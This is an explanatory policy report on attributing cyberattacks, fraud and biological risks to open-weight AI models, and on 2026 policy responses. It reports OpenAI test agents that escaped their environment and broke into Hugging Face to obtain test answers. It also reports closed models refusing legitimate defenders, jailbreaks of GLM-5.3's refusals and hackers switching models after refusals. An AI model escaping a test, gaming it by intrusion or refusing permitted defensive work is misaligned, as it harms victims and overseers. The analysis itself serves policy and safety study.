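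These signs show that some AI model wrote the code, but many models write like this. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on investigations at victims' sites, activity within Gemini and the group's own research. Google can look through Gemini activity for signs that its model was used in an attack, but it has no equivalent source for other developers' models or for an open-weight model on a private server.

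### Fingerprints

Researchers have tried to turn this kind of judgement into a measurement. Models differ slightly in word choice, sentence length and how they organise an answer. A fingerprinting program learns these patterns from samples whose source is known, then compares a text of unknown origin with those patterns.

In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) tested whether a program could identify which model wrote a text. They collected answers to 799 prompts from eight models, each from a different family, including closed models such as GPT-4.1 and open ones such as DeepSeek V4 Flash. The program picked the right model 81 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. Word choice alone gave 80 per cent accuracy. When the researchers heavily rewrote the texts before testing them, accuracy fell to 56 per cent.

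Accuracy depends heavily on the kind of text. In a separate test on unfamiliar prompts, the program was right 95 per cent of the time for arguments and advice but only 36 per cent of the time when the model had been asked to rewrite something. A model that has to follow its source closely has less room to show its habits. Identification may also be harder in hacking cases, where much of the evidence is code and commands that must take a certain form to work. Modarres and colleagues tested prose, so the 81 per cent figure may not apply to malware.

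Short texts are also harder to trace to a model. With only 50 words of heavily rewritten text, accuracy was between 22 and 27 per cent, and a fraudulent text message may be even shorter.

The most serious limitation for an investigation is that the program always names one of the eight sources on its fixed list, even if the real source is not among them. An attacker may well have a derivative that no investigator has seen. Modarres and colleagues say their method should not be the sole basis for decisions about individuals.

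#### Modified and distilled models

Derivatives behave differently from the original model. Modarres and colleagues gave two small open models extra training in mathematics, at varying strengths. Their program could distinguish a derivative from its parent more easily when the change was stronger. Neighbouring versions were much harder to tell apart, and for one of the two models the program did little better than chance. An investigator might therefore fail to identify a derivative's model family, or identify the family but not the version.

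Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, causes a different problem because the new model may pick up some of the old one's traits. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic has accused Moonshot and DeepSeek, among others, of copying its models. If they did, some text from their open-weight models could resemble Claude's.

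A distilled model may resemble the model it learned from less than one would expect. Modarres and colleagues compared three distilled models with their originals. Their program told one pair apart almost perfectly and the other two about 75 and 78 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. But the program had samples from both models in each pair. An investigator with samples from only the original model could still mistake the distilled model's output for the original's.

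### Watermarks

A watermark is a pattern that a developer deliberately adds to a model's text. Usually, the provider's server uses a secret key to select certain words and slightly favours them as the model writes. Readers do not notice, but someone with the key can count those words and calculate whether there are too many to be a coincidence.

A watermark added by adjusting how a model chooses words does not carry over to a downloaded model, because the person running it controls that step. The developer has to train the watermark into the weights instead, so that the model produces it by itself. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, tested five such watermarks on a small Llama model. Four of them could be detected at least 98 per cent of the time on the unaltered model, with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. They mostly survived when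 the researchers compressed the model to run on cheaper hardware.

Ordinary further training did far more damage to the watermarks. After a long round of training on general text, the best of the five was detectable in only 29 per cent of the model's output. Training on mathematics did less damage. People customise models in these ways every day without intending to remove a watermark, and Gloaguen and colleagues concluded that none of the five was durable.

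Later methods work better at first. The watermark in *OpenMarkX* (2025) detected 92 per cent of output across three models, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. On one of those models, further training cut detection to 43 per cent and then to 17 per cent. *MarkTune* (2025), by contrast, reports a watermark that held up well against both edits to the text and changes to the model. But *OpenStamp* (2026) found that further training weakened every watermark it tested in this way, although its own method lost the least.

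Even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections when few of the files it checks came from the watermarked model. Suppose investigators check 10,000 suspicious files, of which 100 came from that model. A detector with the *OpenMarkX* figures would find 92 of those 100. It would also wrongly flag 99 of the other 9,900, so more than half of its 191 positive results would be false. A positive result is therefore weak evidence unless investigators have other reasons to suspect the file.

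A watermark can help investigators only if the developer added it before releasing the weights, because it cannot be added to copies that people already have. Investigators also need the key or the developer's help, which may be hard to get if the developer is in a rival country.

Distillation also makes a positive result ambiguous. Gloaguen and colleagues describe how a model can acquire a watermark by training on watermarked text. Developers do this on purpose, but it could also happen by accident if someone trained an open-weight model on a closed model's watermarked answers. The open-weight model's text would then carry the closed model's watermark.

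#### Planted responses

*Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a method meant for disputes over who owns a model. The developer trains the model to give a particular response to a secret prompt, and the paper reports that this survived extensive further training. The method could also help police who have seized a computer and want to know where the model on it came from, since they can prompt the model directly. It doesn't help when investigators have only a stolen database or a fraudulent email.

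### When an attacker uses several models

All of these methods become less useful when an attacker uses more than one model. Cisco Talos describes a Spanish-speaking hacker who gave up on a model that refused to help and switched to an uncensored one, which then found and exploited real weaknesses. Code from such an operation may combine output from both models with the hacker's own changes. A fingerprinting program designed to identify a single author could attribute that code to either model, or to a third.

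Even with perfect logs, investigators would have to use judgement to say how much of the harm came from open-weight models in a case that also involved closed ones, such as the South Korean bank attacks. They would first have to match each important step to a model.

### Why open models are probably undercounted

Investigators have more ways to identify a closed model, so the solved cases probably understate the share of attacks that use open ones. This bias could be large, as an example with invented figures shows.

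Suppose there are 100 serious attacks, half using open-weight models and half using closed ones. Suppose also that investigators identify the model in 60 per cent of the attacks that use closed models and 10 per cent of those that use open-weight models.

| Illustrative figures | Closed model | Open-weight model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Model identified | 30 | 5 | 35 |
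| Model not identified | 20 | 45 | 65 |

Open-weight models account for 5 of the 35 solved cases, or 14 per cent, but their true share of all cases is 50 per cent. If investigators could identify the model in 30 per cent of the open-weight cases, the apparent share would rise to a third without any change in the attacks.

A statistician who knew the true identification rates could correct the count by dividing 30 by 0.6 and 5 by 0.1, which gives 50 of each. But nobody knows those rates, because calculating them would require knowing which models were used in the unsolved cases.

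Some evidence suggests that the bias is real. Axios reported that hackers in the Cisco study mostly used closed models. The study's logs came from programs such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini, so they were likely to show the models those programs normally use. Skilled attackers who choose open models to avoid monitoring might not give up much, since Lawfare reports that such models already speed up hacking for expert users.

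However, the real identification rate for open models may be well above 10 per cent, at least for the worst attacks. Providers do not have to publish every case they find, so the public record includes fewer closed-model attacks than it otherwise would. A very serious attack would also prompt a much larger investigation than an ordinary break-in.

The bias could delay an end to open releases by making them look safer than they are. But the decision to stop them may depend on one terrible event rather than the number of incidents, and then it would matter most whether investigators can identify the model used in that event.

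### Blaming an open model too quickly

The opposite mistake is to blame an open-weight model because nobody can find evidence of a closed one. In the illustrative example, 45 of the 65 unsolved attacks involved open-weight models, so an official who blamed one for every unsolved attack would be right about 69 per cent of the time. That is a weak basis for a ban, and the 69 per cent figure assumes that half of all attacks use open-weight models. If only 20 of the 100 attacks did, 18 of the 50 unsolved ones would involve open-weight models, and the official would be wrong nearly two-thirds of the time.

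The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how such a mistake could happen. In an early statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the company said it did not know whether the attacker was using a closed model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight one. The attackers turned out to be OpenAI's own agents, which had escaped from a test. METR (2026), an independent evaluation group, later found that about 700 of them had taken part.

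In that incident, Hugging Face used an open-weight model to analyse the attack. Closed models had refused to help because they could not distinguish its staff from hackers, so the company ran its own copy of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model. Someone who had heard only that a Chinese open-weight model was running on Hugging Face's systems that week could have wrongly concluded that it was used in the attack.

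Ruling out a few models does little to identify the one used. After Google excluded Gemini and Mythos in the May case, the model could still have been one of OpenAI's or xAI's, another of Anthropic's Claude models, or any open-weight model.

A hacker's nationality is an even poorer guide to which model was used. The Chinese group that Anthropic caught in 2025 used an American closed model, although capable Chinese open-weight models were already available. Nationality can also be hard to establish. Cisco Talos was fairly sure that one hacker spoke Turkish but cautioned that language alone cannot show where someone is from.

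Some accusers will have something to gain. Companies that sell closed models compete with developers that give theirs away, and American officials may find it easier to blame a Chinese model than an American one. Their accusations may still be true. Developers of open-weight models have just as much reason to deny responsibility, and they often cannot know whether their model was involved.

A careful report would give separate confidence levels for who the actor was and which model they used, with the evidence for each. There is no common standard for this. NIST found that each AI incident database uses its own criteria and that no central body receives incident reports. A model's name in a database might come from logs on a seized computer or from a journalist's guess, and an official who has to respond within days of an attack may not be able to tell which.

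## Could the harm be shown to depend on the weights being open?

Nobody has yet shown that a particular attack would have failed if a model's weights had been private. Researchers have shown only that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 can build working attacks on current software for about $1,000. A hacker without GLM-5.3 might still have used a closed model, an older open one or their own skill. The link to open weights is easiest to argue for sexual abuse images and hardest for written fraud. The best-known biology experiments tested models that are now more than a year old.

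### The marginal-risk test

The usual approach to this question comes from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024). They argue that the debate should be about marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do without it, and they assess it in six steps. The analyst names a specific threat, estimates how much of that harm already happens without open models, and examines how well existing defences cope. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models make the harm worse, considers how easily defenders could adapt, and states the assumptions and uncertainties.

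Most of the difficulty lies in comparing the open model with the alternatives. An open model that writes a convincing fraudulent email adds little if a closed model, a template from a criminal forum or a fluent accomplice would do as well. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that existing research was insufficient to measure marginal risk, the risk open models add beyond such alternatives, for many kinds of misuse. In two worked examples, they judged it low for automated discovery of software flaws and considerable for fake nude images of real people. The judgement on software flaws concerned the models of early 2024, which were far weaker at hacking than GLM-5.3.

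A closed model's capabilities matter less than how far a criminal can use them. Anthropic's Mythos Preview could build sophisticated attacks in April 2026, but Anthropic gave it only to selected defenders, so most criminals could not use it. However, the hacker whose logs OALABS Research obtained broke into at least 14 companies with ordinary closed models, which rarely refused requests. A fair comparison is therefore between the open model and whatever the same person could have used instead, which differs from one criminal to the next.

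Even a good estimate of marginal risk may not settle who or what to blame for a single event. Suppose that 8 of 100 attempted break-ins would succeed without open-weight models and 10 would succeed with them. Open weights account for 2 of the 10 successes, but nobody can tell which 2, so the chance that any given success depended on open weights is 20 per cent. That chance would exceed 50 per cent only if open weights more than doubled the number of successes. American courts have used similar reasoning to decide whether a chemical caused someone's illness.

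### Small steps that add up

The marginal-risk test has a weakness when developers release one model after another. Each new model may add only a little risk compared with the one before, so every release passes, yet after a year the public can download a model that nobody would have approved in a single step.

CAISI's results on ExploitBench, which tests attack-building, show how quickly gains from one model to the next can add up. GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent, and the next leading open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, scored 32 per cent. GLM-5.3 then scored about 9.8 points out of 16, or roughly 61 per cent.

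| Model | Weights | CAISI's ExploitBench score |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 21% |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 32% |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | about 61% |
| Mythos Preview | Closed | 57% |

For GLM-5.3, CAISI counted the best of three attempts at each task. If it scored the earlier models more strictly, the last jump is smaller than it looks.

A regulator who blocked any release that added more than 15 points would have allowed Kimi K3 and blocked GLM-5.3. If developers had instead published four models, each ten points better than the last, the same regulator would have approved them all, and open models would have become just as capable. The regulator could avoid this by measuring every release against a fixed baseline, such as the open models of January 2026, rather than against the latest model. But it might then block a model that adds nothing to what a rival has already published.

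The same problem arises when investigators look back at an attack. In the Cairn campaign, the attackers used both GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4. Z.ai could plausibly say that the attackers would have managed with DeepSeek's models, and DeepSeek could say the same about Z.ai's. Both could be right even if the attacks depended on having some open-weight model. A government deciding whether to restrict one release would need to know whether the attackers could have managed without that model, but to decide whether to restrict all of them, it would need to know whether they could have managed without any open-weight model.

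### How dangerous is GLM-5.3?

GLM-5.3 is the open-weight model that outsiders have tested most for hacking, though almost everyone who has tested it has a stake in the result. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights by two weeks for extra safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

CAISI published its assessment on 17 September and called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far. It estimated that the model trailed the leading American systems by about four months, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department and assesses foreign rivals' AI as part of its job, so it has some reason to stress the dangers of a Chinese model, but no obvious reason to exaggerate how close China is. Epoch AI, a research organisation,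 puts the lag at six to seven months on its own index of hacking ability, as Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

Z.ai has the opposite interest, since it wants a score high enough to attract customers but not so high that it alarms regulators. Its own ExploitBench figure was 54.4 per cent, against 78.0 per cent for Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Z.ai's figure is fairly close to CAISI's result, and it is probably sound given this rough agreement between a Chinese developer and an American government agency.

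#### A test that nearly missed the danger

Japan's AI Safety Institute, a government body, ran the same benchmark and almost reached the wrong conclusion. 日本時事新聞 describes its work in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The benchmark has 41 tasks, each based on a known flaw in the part of Chrome that runs web programs. The model submits an attack, and a scoring tool runs the attack to test what it can do.

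On the first run GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points out of 16, well below the older GLM-5.2. The institute found from the records that GLM-5.3 had never called the scoring tool in 32 of the 41 tasks. The staff changed three settings that controlled how the model's earlier reasoning was passed back to it and reran the test. This time GLM-5.3 averaged 8.34, compared with 5.22 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 3.37 for GLM-5.2. GLM-5.3 reached the most serious level of attack in eight tasks, Opus 4.8 in one and GLM-5.2 in none.

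Only four weeks earlier, the institute had reported that the spread of such abilities to open-weight models was limited. That conclusion was reasonable for GLM-5.2, the model the institute had tested. But GLM-5.3 had made it obsolete in August, so a government that relied on it in October would have been using outdated evidence.

The institute also warned against reading too much into the high score, because the test covered one component in isolation, without the protections of a complete browser, and the model may have seen published accounts of these flaws during training. It added that a low score under one set of conditions doesn't prove a model lacks an ability, because people who download the weights can change those conditions as much as they like.

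#### Anthropic's comparison with Mythos

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, the model that had caused so much alarm in April. According to *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026), GLM-5.3 produced a working attack in 50 of 410 attempts (12 per cent) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14 per cent), a difference small enough to be chance.

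They also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's refusals between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. This comparison comes closer than the other tests to isolating what openness adds, because the models have similar skills but GLM-5.3 is much easier to misuse.

Still, some of that difference doesn't come from the weights being open. Z.ai could have trained GLM-5.3 to refuse more firmly, and a careless company could offer a closed model with equally weak safeguards. But open weights also let anyone remove the refusals permanently and run the model without a provider watching. Fasano and colleagues say that GLM-5.3 can also help defenders.

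Anthropic has a commercial interest in finding an open rival dangerous. Its count of working attacks is less suspect than its judgement that the rival's safeguards are lax, because by that count the free model performed almost as well as Anthropic's restricted one, which doesn't help Anthropic's business.

#### Whole attacks on simulated networks

The security company Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could carry an attack through many dependent stages. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes 13 scenarios based on real incidents. In each, the model had to choose its own route and recover from failures. It completed three at least once and refused none. Irregular had not seen an open-weight model do better. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, though AsiaOne notes that the two sets of tests were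 not identical.

A company would not buy software that usually fails, but a model that succeeds "at least once" is still worrying as a weapon, because a criminal running a private copy can keep trying.

Irregular had seen the same kind of progress in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. Someone who wanted this help could therefore have tried a closed model months before GLM-5.3 came out, though they would have had to get past the provider's safeguards. Irregular's customers include the closed developers OpenAI and Anthropic, for which it has tested models.

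Irregular also examined successful runs by GLM-5.3 in a separate exercise on finding flaws that researchers had planted in open-source code. In about 80 per cent of those runs, the model drew on code it had memorised in training. A model that has memorised the original code can identify what has changed, so scores on well-known software may overstate what it could do with unfamiliar software.

#### An attack on current software

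Epoch AI's experiment avoids most of that problem. When Mozilla fixes a security flaw in its Firefox browser, the fix appears in the public code some time before users receive the update. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could use this interval, known as the patch gap, to attack people still waiting for the update.

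KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) describes a test in which GLM-5.3 received a particular version of Firefox, some simple tools and the public information available up to that version's release. After the first instruction, the model worked without help. Its task was to build a web page that could read files on the computer of anyone who merely visited it. It succeeded against all six versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October, at about $1,000 each. The weights had been public since August, so the model could not have memorised the repairs to those versions.

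Each attack took between 12 and 48 hours to develop, and Mozilla fixed the main vulnerability on 27 October, after Epoch warned it. *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026), an item on a Russian Linux news site, reports that the same approach failed against Chrome, even though Epoch spent about $100,000 on the attempt.

Epoch is a nonprofit with no model to sell, though OpenAI paid for one of its best-known benchmarks. Its experiment is the best public evidence that an open-weight model could cause serious harm, but it is weaker evidence that the harm would depend on the weights being open. Skilled people studied security fixes this way long before language models, and Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) points out that researchers can find many of the same flaws as Mythos without using it. GLM-5.3 makes the work cheaper and lets more people do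 it. A closed model might do the same work, but its provider would have a day or two to notice plainly suspicious requests.

Privacy of this kind is central to Saxe's argument in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*. Saxe argues that most criminal groups are not held back by any single task, and would gain more from private agents that help with many tasks at once without a company monitoring them. Japan's institute mentions a reported case in which attackers installed an open-weight model on cloud servers they had hijacked.

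### Would an open-weight Mythos have been "fine"?

The researcher Nathan Lambert, who has helped build open models and writes about them, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from GLM-5.3. In early October he argued that if the weights of Mythos had become public in April 2026, the world would have been "more or less fine".

He reasoned that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos and that anyone had been able to download it for more than a month, with little public sign of a change. He expected such a release to cause more security incidents, but thought they would accelerate existing trouble rather than bring a new kind of disaster. He wrote that people who warned of crippled infrastructure had made a testable prediction, and that it looked likely to fail.

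Some of Lambert's critics objected that nobody serious had predicted a true disaster. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) quotes the predictions he found when he went back to look. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had said in April that Mythos would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states. Anthropic had written more carefully that the fallout from the spread of such abilities could be severe. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz had predicted chaos, which Lambert considers more accurate.

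By the time he published this on 30 October, a run of serious software flaws, including PHP2Shell, had made his earlier confidence look riskier. He wrote that he still largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it. He conceded that he should have said what he meant by "fine", and that some people in AI safety deserved more credit for describing a new period of instability. He now expects the software industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it works. He thinks "fine" understates the disruption for people who had not expected any turbulence.

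He also used Epoch's Firefox experiment to explain why a dangerous ability may do little damage. Someone with a working attack must still get victims to visit a prepared web page and then profit from what the attack steals, and either step can fail.

Lambert's original argument has two weaknesses that his revision only partly addresses. The first is that investigators need time to find and report attacks, so a month without public evidence is roughly what one would expect even if attackers had started at once. Lambert wrote on 6 October, about the time of the South Korean bank break-ins, which partly involved GLM-5.3. Unit 42's findings on GLM-5.2 did not appear until November.

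The other weakness is that defenders had a head start. Between April and August, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. If criminals had received the model on the same day as the defenders, those flaws would still have been unknown. We can therefore infer little from a fairly quiet September about how an open release in April would have gone, and the quiet may even be a result of the head start.

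But defenders would have had the weights too, including the many who were not on Anthropic's list. The attacks that have come to light since October exposed a great deal of personal data but crippled no infrastructure, which fits Lambert's prediction better than Wiblin's. On the evidence so far, "an acceleration" describes well what open-weight models have done to hacking, but it is a poor guide to what a stronger model would do.

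### Biology

Researchers can run controlled experiments on biological risk, which they can't do with hacking campaigns. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to work with or without AI models. Both groups could use the internet, and both attempted a set of biology tasks in a real laboratory, so the difference in their results is a direct estimate of what the AI added.

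AI made no significant difference to the main result. Four people in the group with AI (about 5 per cent) completed the core set of tasks, against five (about 7 per cent) in the group without it. With numbers this small, the trial could easily have missed even a doubling of the success rate.

The trial found signs of a smaller benefit. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and a later analysis estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. If 1.4 is correct, the chance that any given success depended on AI would be about 29 per cent (1 − 1/1.4). At the top of the range it would be 62 per cent, so the trial does not rule out a serious effect, though it does not demonstrate one either.

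It also doesn't directly measure the effect of open weights, because the comparison was between AI and the internet. To show that openness mattered, researchers would need a third group using closed models with their safeguards on.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI, before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, trained the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, on the assumption that somebody else would try. The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its threshold for high risk. It was slightly better at biology than other open models of the time, but did not advance the frontier much.

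OpenAI wanted to release the model, so a reassuring result served its interests. The test was still demanding, because the company examined what malicious users could turn the model into as well as how it behaved at release. Few developers have published anything comparable.

Both experiments are now mainly of historical interest, because Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 are far more capable in general than o3 or anything else available in mid-2025. A model that can work alone for hours might help a novice in ways that a question-and-answer assistant could not, but better models may hit the same practical limits in the laboratory. Neither the reassuring results of 2025 nor the newer models' higher scores on written tests can settle how much the open models of late 2026 would help a novice.

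If someone with no training carried out a biological attack with an open-weight model's help, their success would be hard to explain without the model. That could support an argument that the attack would not have happened but for the open weights, especially if there were logs of a closed model refusing the same questions. An attack by a trained biologist would be much harder to blame on the weights, even if the model was on the biologist's laptop.

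### Fraud

Fraud is probably the most common misuse of open-weight models and the hardest to blame on openness. Axios reported in June 2026 that GLM-5.2 cost roughly half as much to run as its closed rivals and made it easier for criminals to automate and personalise their attacks. But halving a tiny cost changes little. Suppose a criminal needs 10,000 messages to steal $5,000, and a closed model writes them for $10 (these figures are invented). An open model at half the price would save $5, or 0.1% of the takings.

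Human labour is cheap as well, and for some gangs it is nearly free. The UN human rights office estimated in 2023 that criminals were holding at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and around 100,000 in Cambodia and forcing them to run online scams. Gangs like these were stealing billions of dollars before capable open-weight models existed. A model might replace their workers, but scam victims could lose much the same amount either way.

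Openness would matter more where a closed service can obstruct the misuse. A company that sells voice cloning can ask for proof that the speaker has agreed, and it can ban a customer who copies a stranger's voice. Someone with an open copy of the model avoids both. A provider can also notice when one customer holds thousands of similar conversations with elderly strangers. If closed providers became much better at stopping fraud, open-weight models would account for a larger share of the fraud that remained. At present, fraudsters can use open or closed models, and Anthropic still finds them on its own service.

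A convincing case would be one in which a criminal group lost its accounts with closed providers, switched to an open-weight model and then stole far more. Nobody seems to have documented such a case.

### What a convincing case would need

The most useful evidence in a single case would be logs showing that a closed model refused to help a hacker, who then broke in with an open-weight one. The usual reply, that the hacker could have used a closed model, would then be much weaker. Two known cases come close. The hacker in Zhuhai moved to DeepSeek after refusals from OpenAI, but used DeepSeek's own service and broke into nothing with it. The Spanish-speaking hacker described by Cisco Talos switched to an uncensored model and succeeded. If that model was derived from an open one, this case may be the closest to proof in the public record, though the hacker might also have found a closed model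 that would help.

Sexual abuse images can support the argument without such logs, because an offender without a modified open model would face a closed service's filters and could not draw a realistic picture by hand. It would still be unclear whether an older open model would have been enough, and ending releases now would do little about the images people can already make with older models.

For hacking, it would be easier to show that the harm depended on open weights with a large number of attacks than with one. If break-ins by unskilled attackers rose sharply after a particular model was released, and most of the attackers whose models were known had used that model, investigators could reasonably blame the weights for much of the rise. The argument would be weakest for an attack by a state, because a state has skilled staff and may have good models of its own.

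Officials probably wouldn't wait for counterfactual evidence, which takes months to gather. Lambert complains that exaggerated language about Mythos led the US federal government to see it as a cyber weapon. If so, officials formed that view from test results and warnings, before any attack. A minister facing closed hospitals would be even less willing to wait, and could defend a precaution by pointing to what the model could do next time.

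The argument that the harm would have happened anyway is more likely to matter once developers and foreign governments challenge a restriction. It can also persuade officials not to impose one at all. Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and argues that governments should put their effort into securing their systems instead. An official who accepts that view has little reason to restrict open weights, even after an attack that clearly depended on them.

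## Did the security shocks of 2026 turn policy against open models?

Developers were still releasing open-weight models in early December 2026, after three large security events in the second half of the year that could have turned governments against such models. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which used an open-weight model to investigate the attack. Researchers found critical flaws in the software behind most websites with the help of closed models, and programmers rushed to repair them in October. At the end of October, hackers stole $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and nobody has publicly identified any AI model they used.

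The Hugging Face break-in probably did the least direct damage of the three, yet it set off the biggest argument about open weights.

### A closed attacker and an open defender

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how an AI agent system spread through several of the company's internal systems over a weekend. The intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several login credentials. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the public models that its users download.

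Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. It had been testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, with some of their safeguards turned off. The models escaped from the test environment and, by OpenAI's early account, broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

After that, nobody could reasonably blame open weights for the attack. OpenAI tightened the controls on its research systems, accepting that this would slow its work. It also deactivated and encrypted the prototype, which it could do because it had never released the weights.

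After closed models refused to help, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. The model ran on Hugging Face's own machines, so the attack data and the credentials in it never left the company.

Some accounts overstated GLM-5.2's role. In *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, Perrigo (2026) reported that Hugging Face said it had been able to detect the intrusion only by using a Chinese open-weight model. According to Hugging Face's own disclosure, its monitoring system detected the intrusion, and the company used GLM-5.2 afterwards to analyse the logs.

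OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted defenders better access to its models. Closed providers could do the same for other defenders, which would weaken the argument that defenders need open weights. But a company that had not applied before an attack would lose time, and it would still have to send sensitive data to an outside provider.

### How the industry responded

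Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and teacher, thought the episode showed that open models increase safety by making defence easier. In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, Ng (2026) wrote that a closed model had carried out the attack, other closed models had failed to help the defenders, and an open model had helped them.

This is a fair description of one incident, but it does not show whether open models generally help defenders more than attackers. OpenAI's models were also running with reduced safeguards, and anyone can permanently reduce the safeguards on an open-weight model.

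On 24 July, dozens of companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed a letter urging the US government not to ban open weights. The letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had more than 270 signatories by 3 August. The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they argue that a ban would be the wrong response because defenders need models as capable as those attackers use.

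The letter had other causes besides the break-in, and one of them may have mattered more. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces the campaign to the debut of Moonshot's Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models. By 20 July, the day before OpenAI's admission, officials were reportedly already considering a ban on leading Chinese models. The letter does not mention the break-in, but Perrigo sees it as the background to the whole campaign, which he describes as an effort to prevent a crackdown on open models.

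The link is clearer for the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia launched on 27 July to develop open tools for cyber defence. In the announcement, *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, Nvidia uses the break-in as its main example and asks regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". It lists more than 100 partners, including CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, whose researchers later traced attacks to DeepSeek's models and GLM-5.2. SpaceXAI, another member, planned to release the weights of its Grok models.

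Commercial interests explain much of this support. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that Nvidia gains from every model that needs its chips, while OpenAI and Anthropic make money by selling access to closed models. But OpenAI and Google signed the letter too. Both publish smaller open-weight models, so a broad ban would have affected them.

#### Amodei's alternative to a ban

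Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a company statement that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He argued that barring American businesses from using such models would not stop criminals, because criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

Amodei thinks open weights may be riskier than closed ones, because nobody can withdraw them and their use is hard to monitor. He wants mandatory safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He says the tests would have to be global and include China to be effective.

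He also disputes the letter's claim that broad access helps defenders. His main example is biology, where an attacker might use widely available materials to quickly turn a virus into a weapon, but the defence could take years.

Mandatory testing could end some open releases without a ban. If a closed model failed, its developer could add filters on its servers and try again, but an open-weight model would have to be safe even after someone had removed its safeguards. If the strongest models could not meet that standard, a rule that applied equally to open and closed models would in practice block only the open ones. Anthropic would benefit commercially from this, although Amodei says protecting American companies from competition has never been his goal.

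### What could a shutdown order do?

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress on 23 July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or limit an AI model in an emergency. Its sponsors are Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that a company could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day for ignoring an order.

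The break-in gave the bill urgency but did not inspire it. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face told the public about the attack. The bill might not have applied to the break-in, because it excludes incidents during structured testing. OpenAI's models were being tested, but they had left the test environment by the time they reached Hugging Face.

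The "AI Kill Switch" bill covers companies that offer a model through an interface or hosted service and make at least $500 million a year from it, if the model took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. Rep. Ted Lieu said in an interview on 6 August that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models. He called them "a difficult problem" because people can change them in any way they like after release (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

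Open-weight models could come under the law later. The department would have to update the definitions of covered companies and models every year and consider, among other factors, how developers make the weights available. The current text might already apply to a large cloud company that earns enough from hosting an open-weight model.

If a criminal used a private copy of Amazon's Ergo to cause a disaster, the US government might be able to order Amazon to stop offering the model through its own service, but that would not affect the criminal's copy. If the model came from Z.ai or Moonshot instead, American law probably couldn't reach the developer either.

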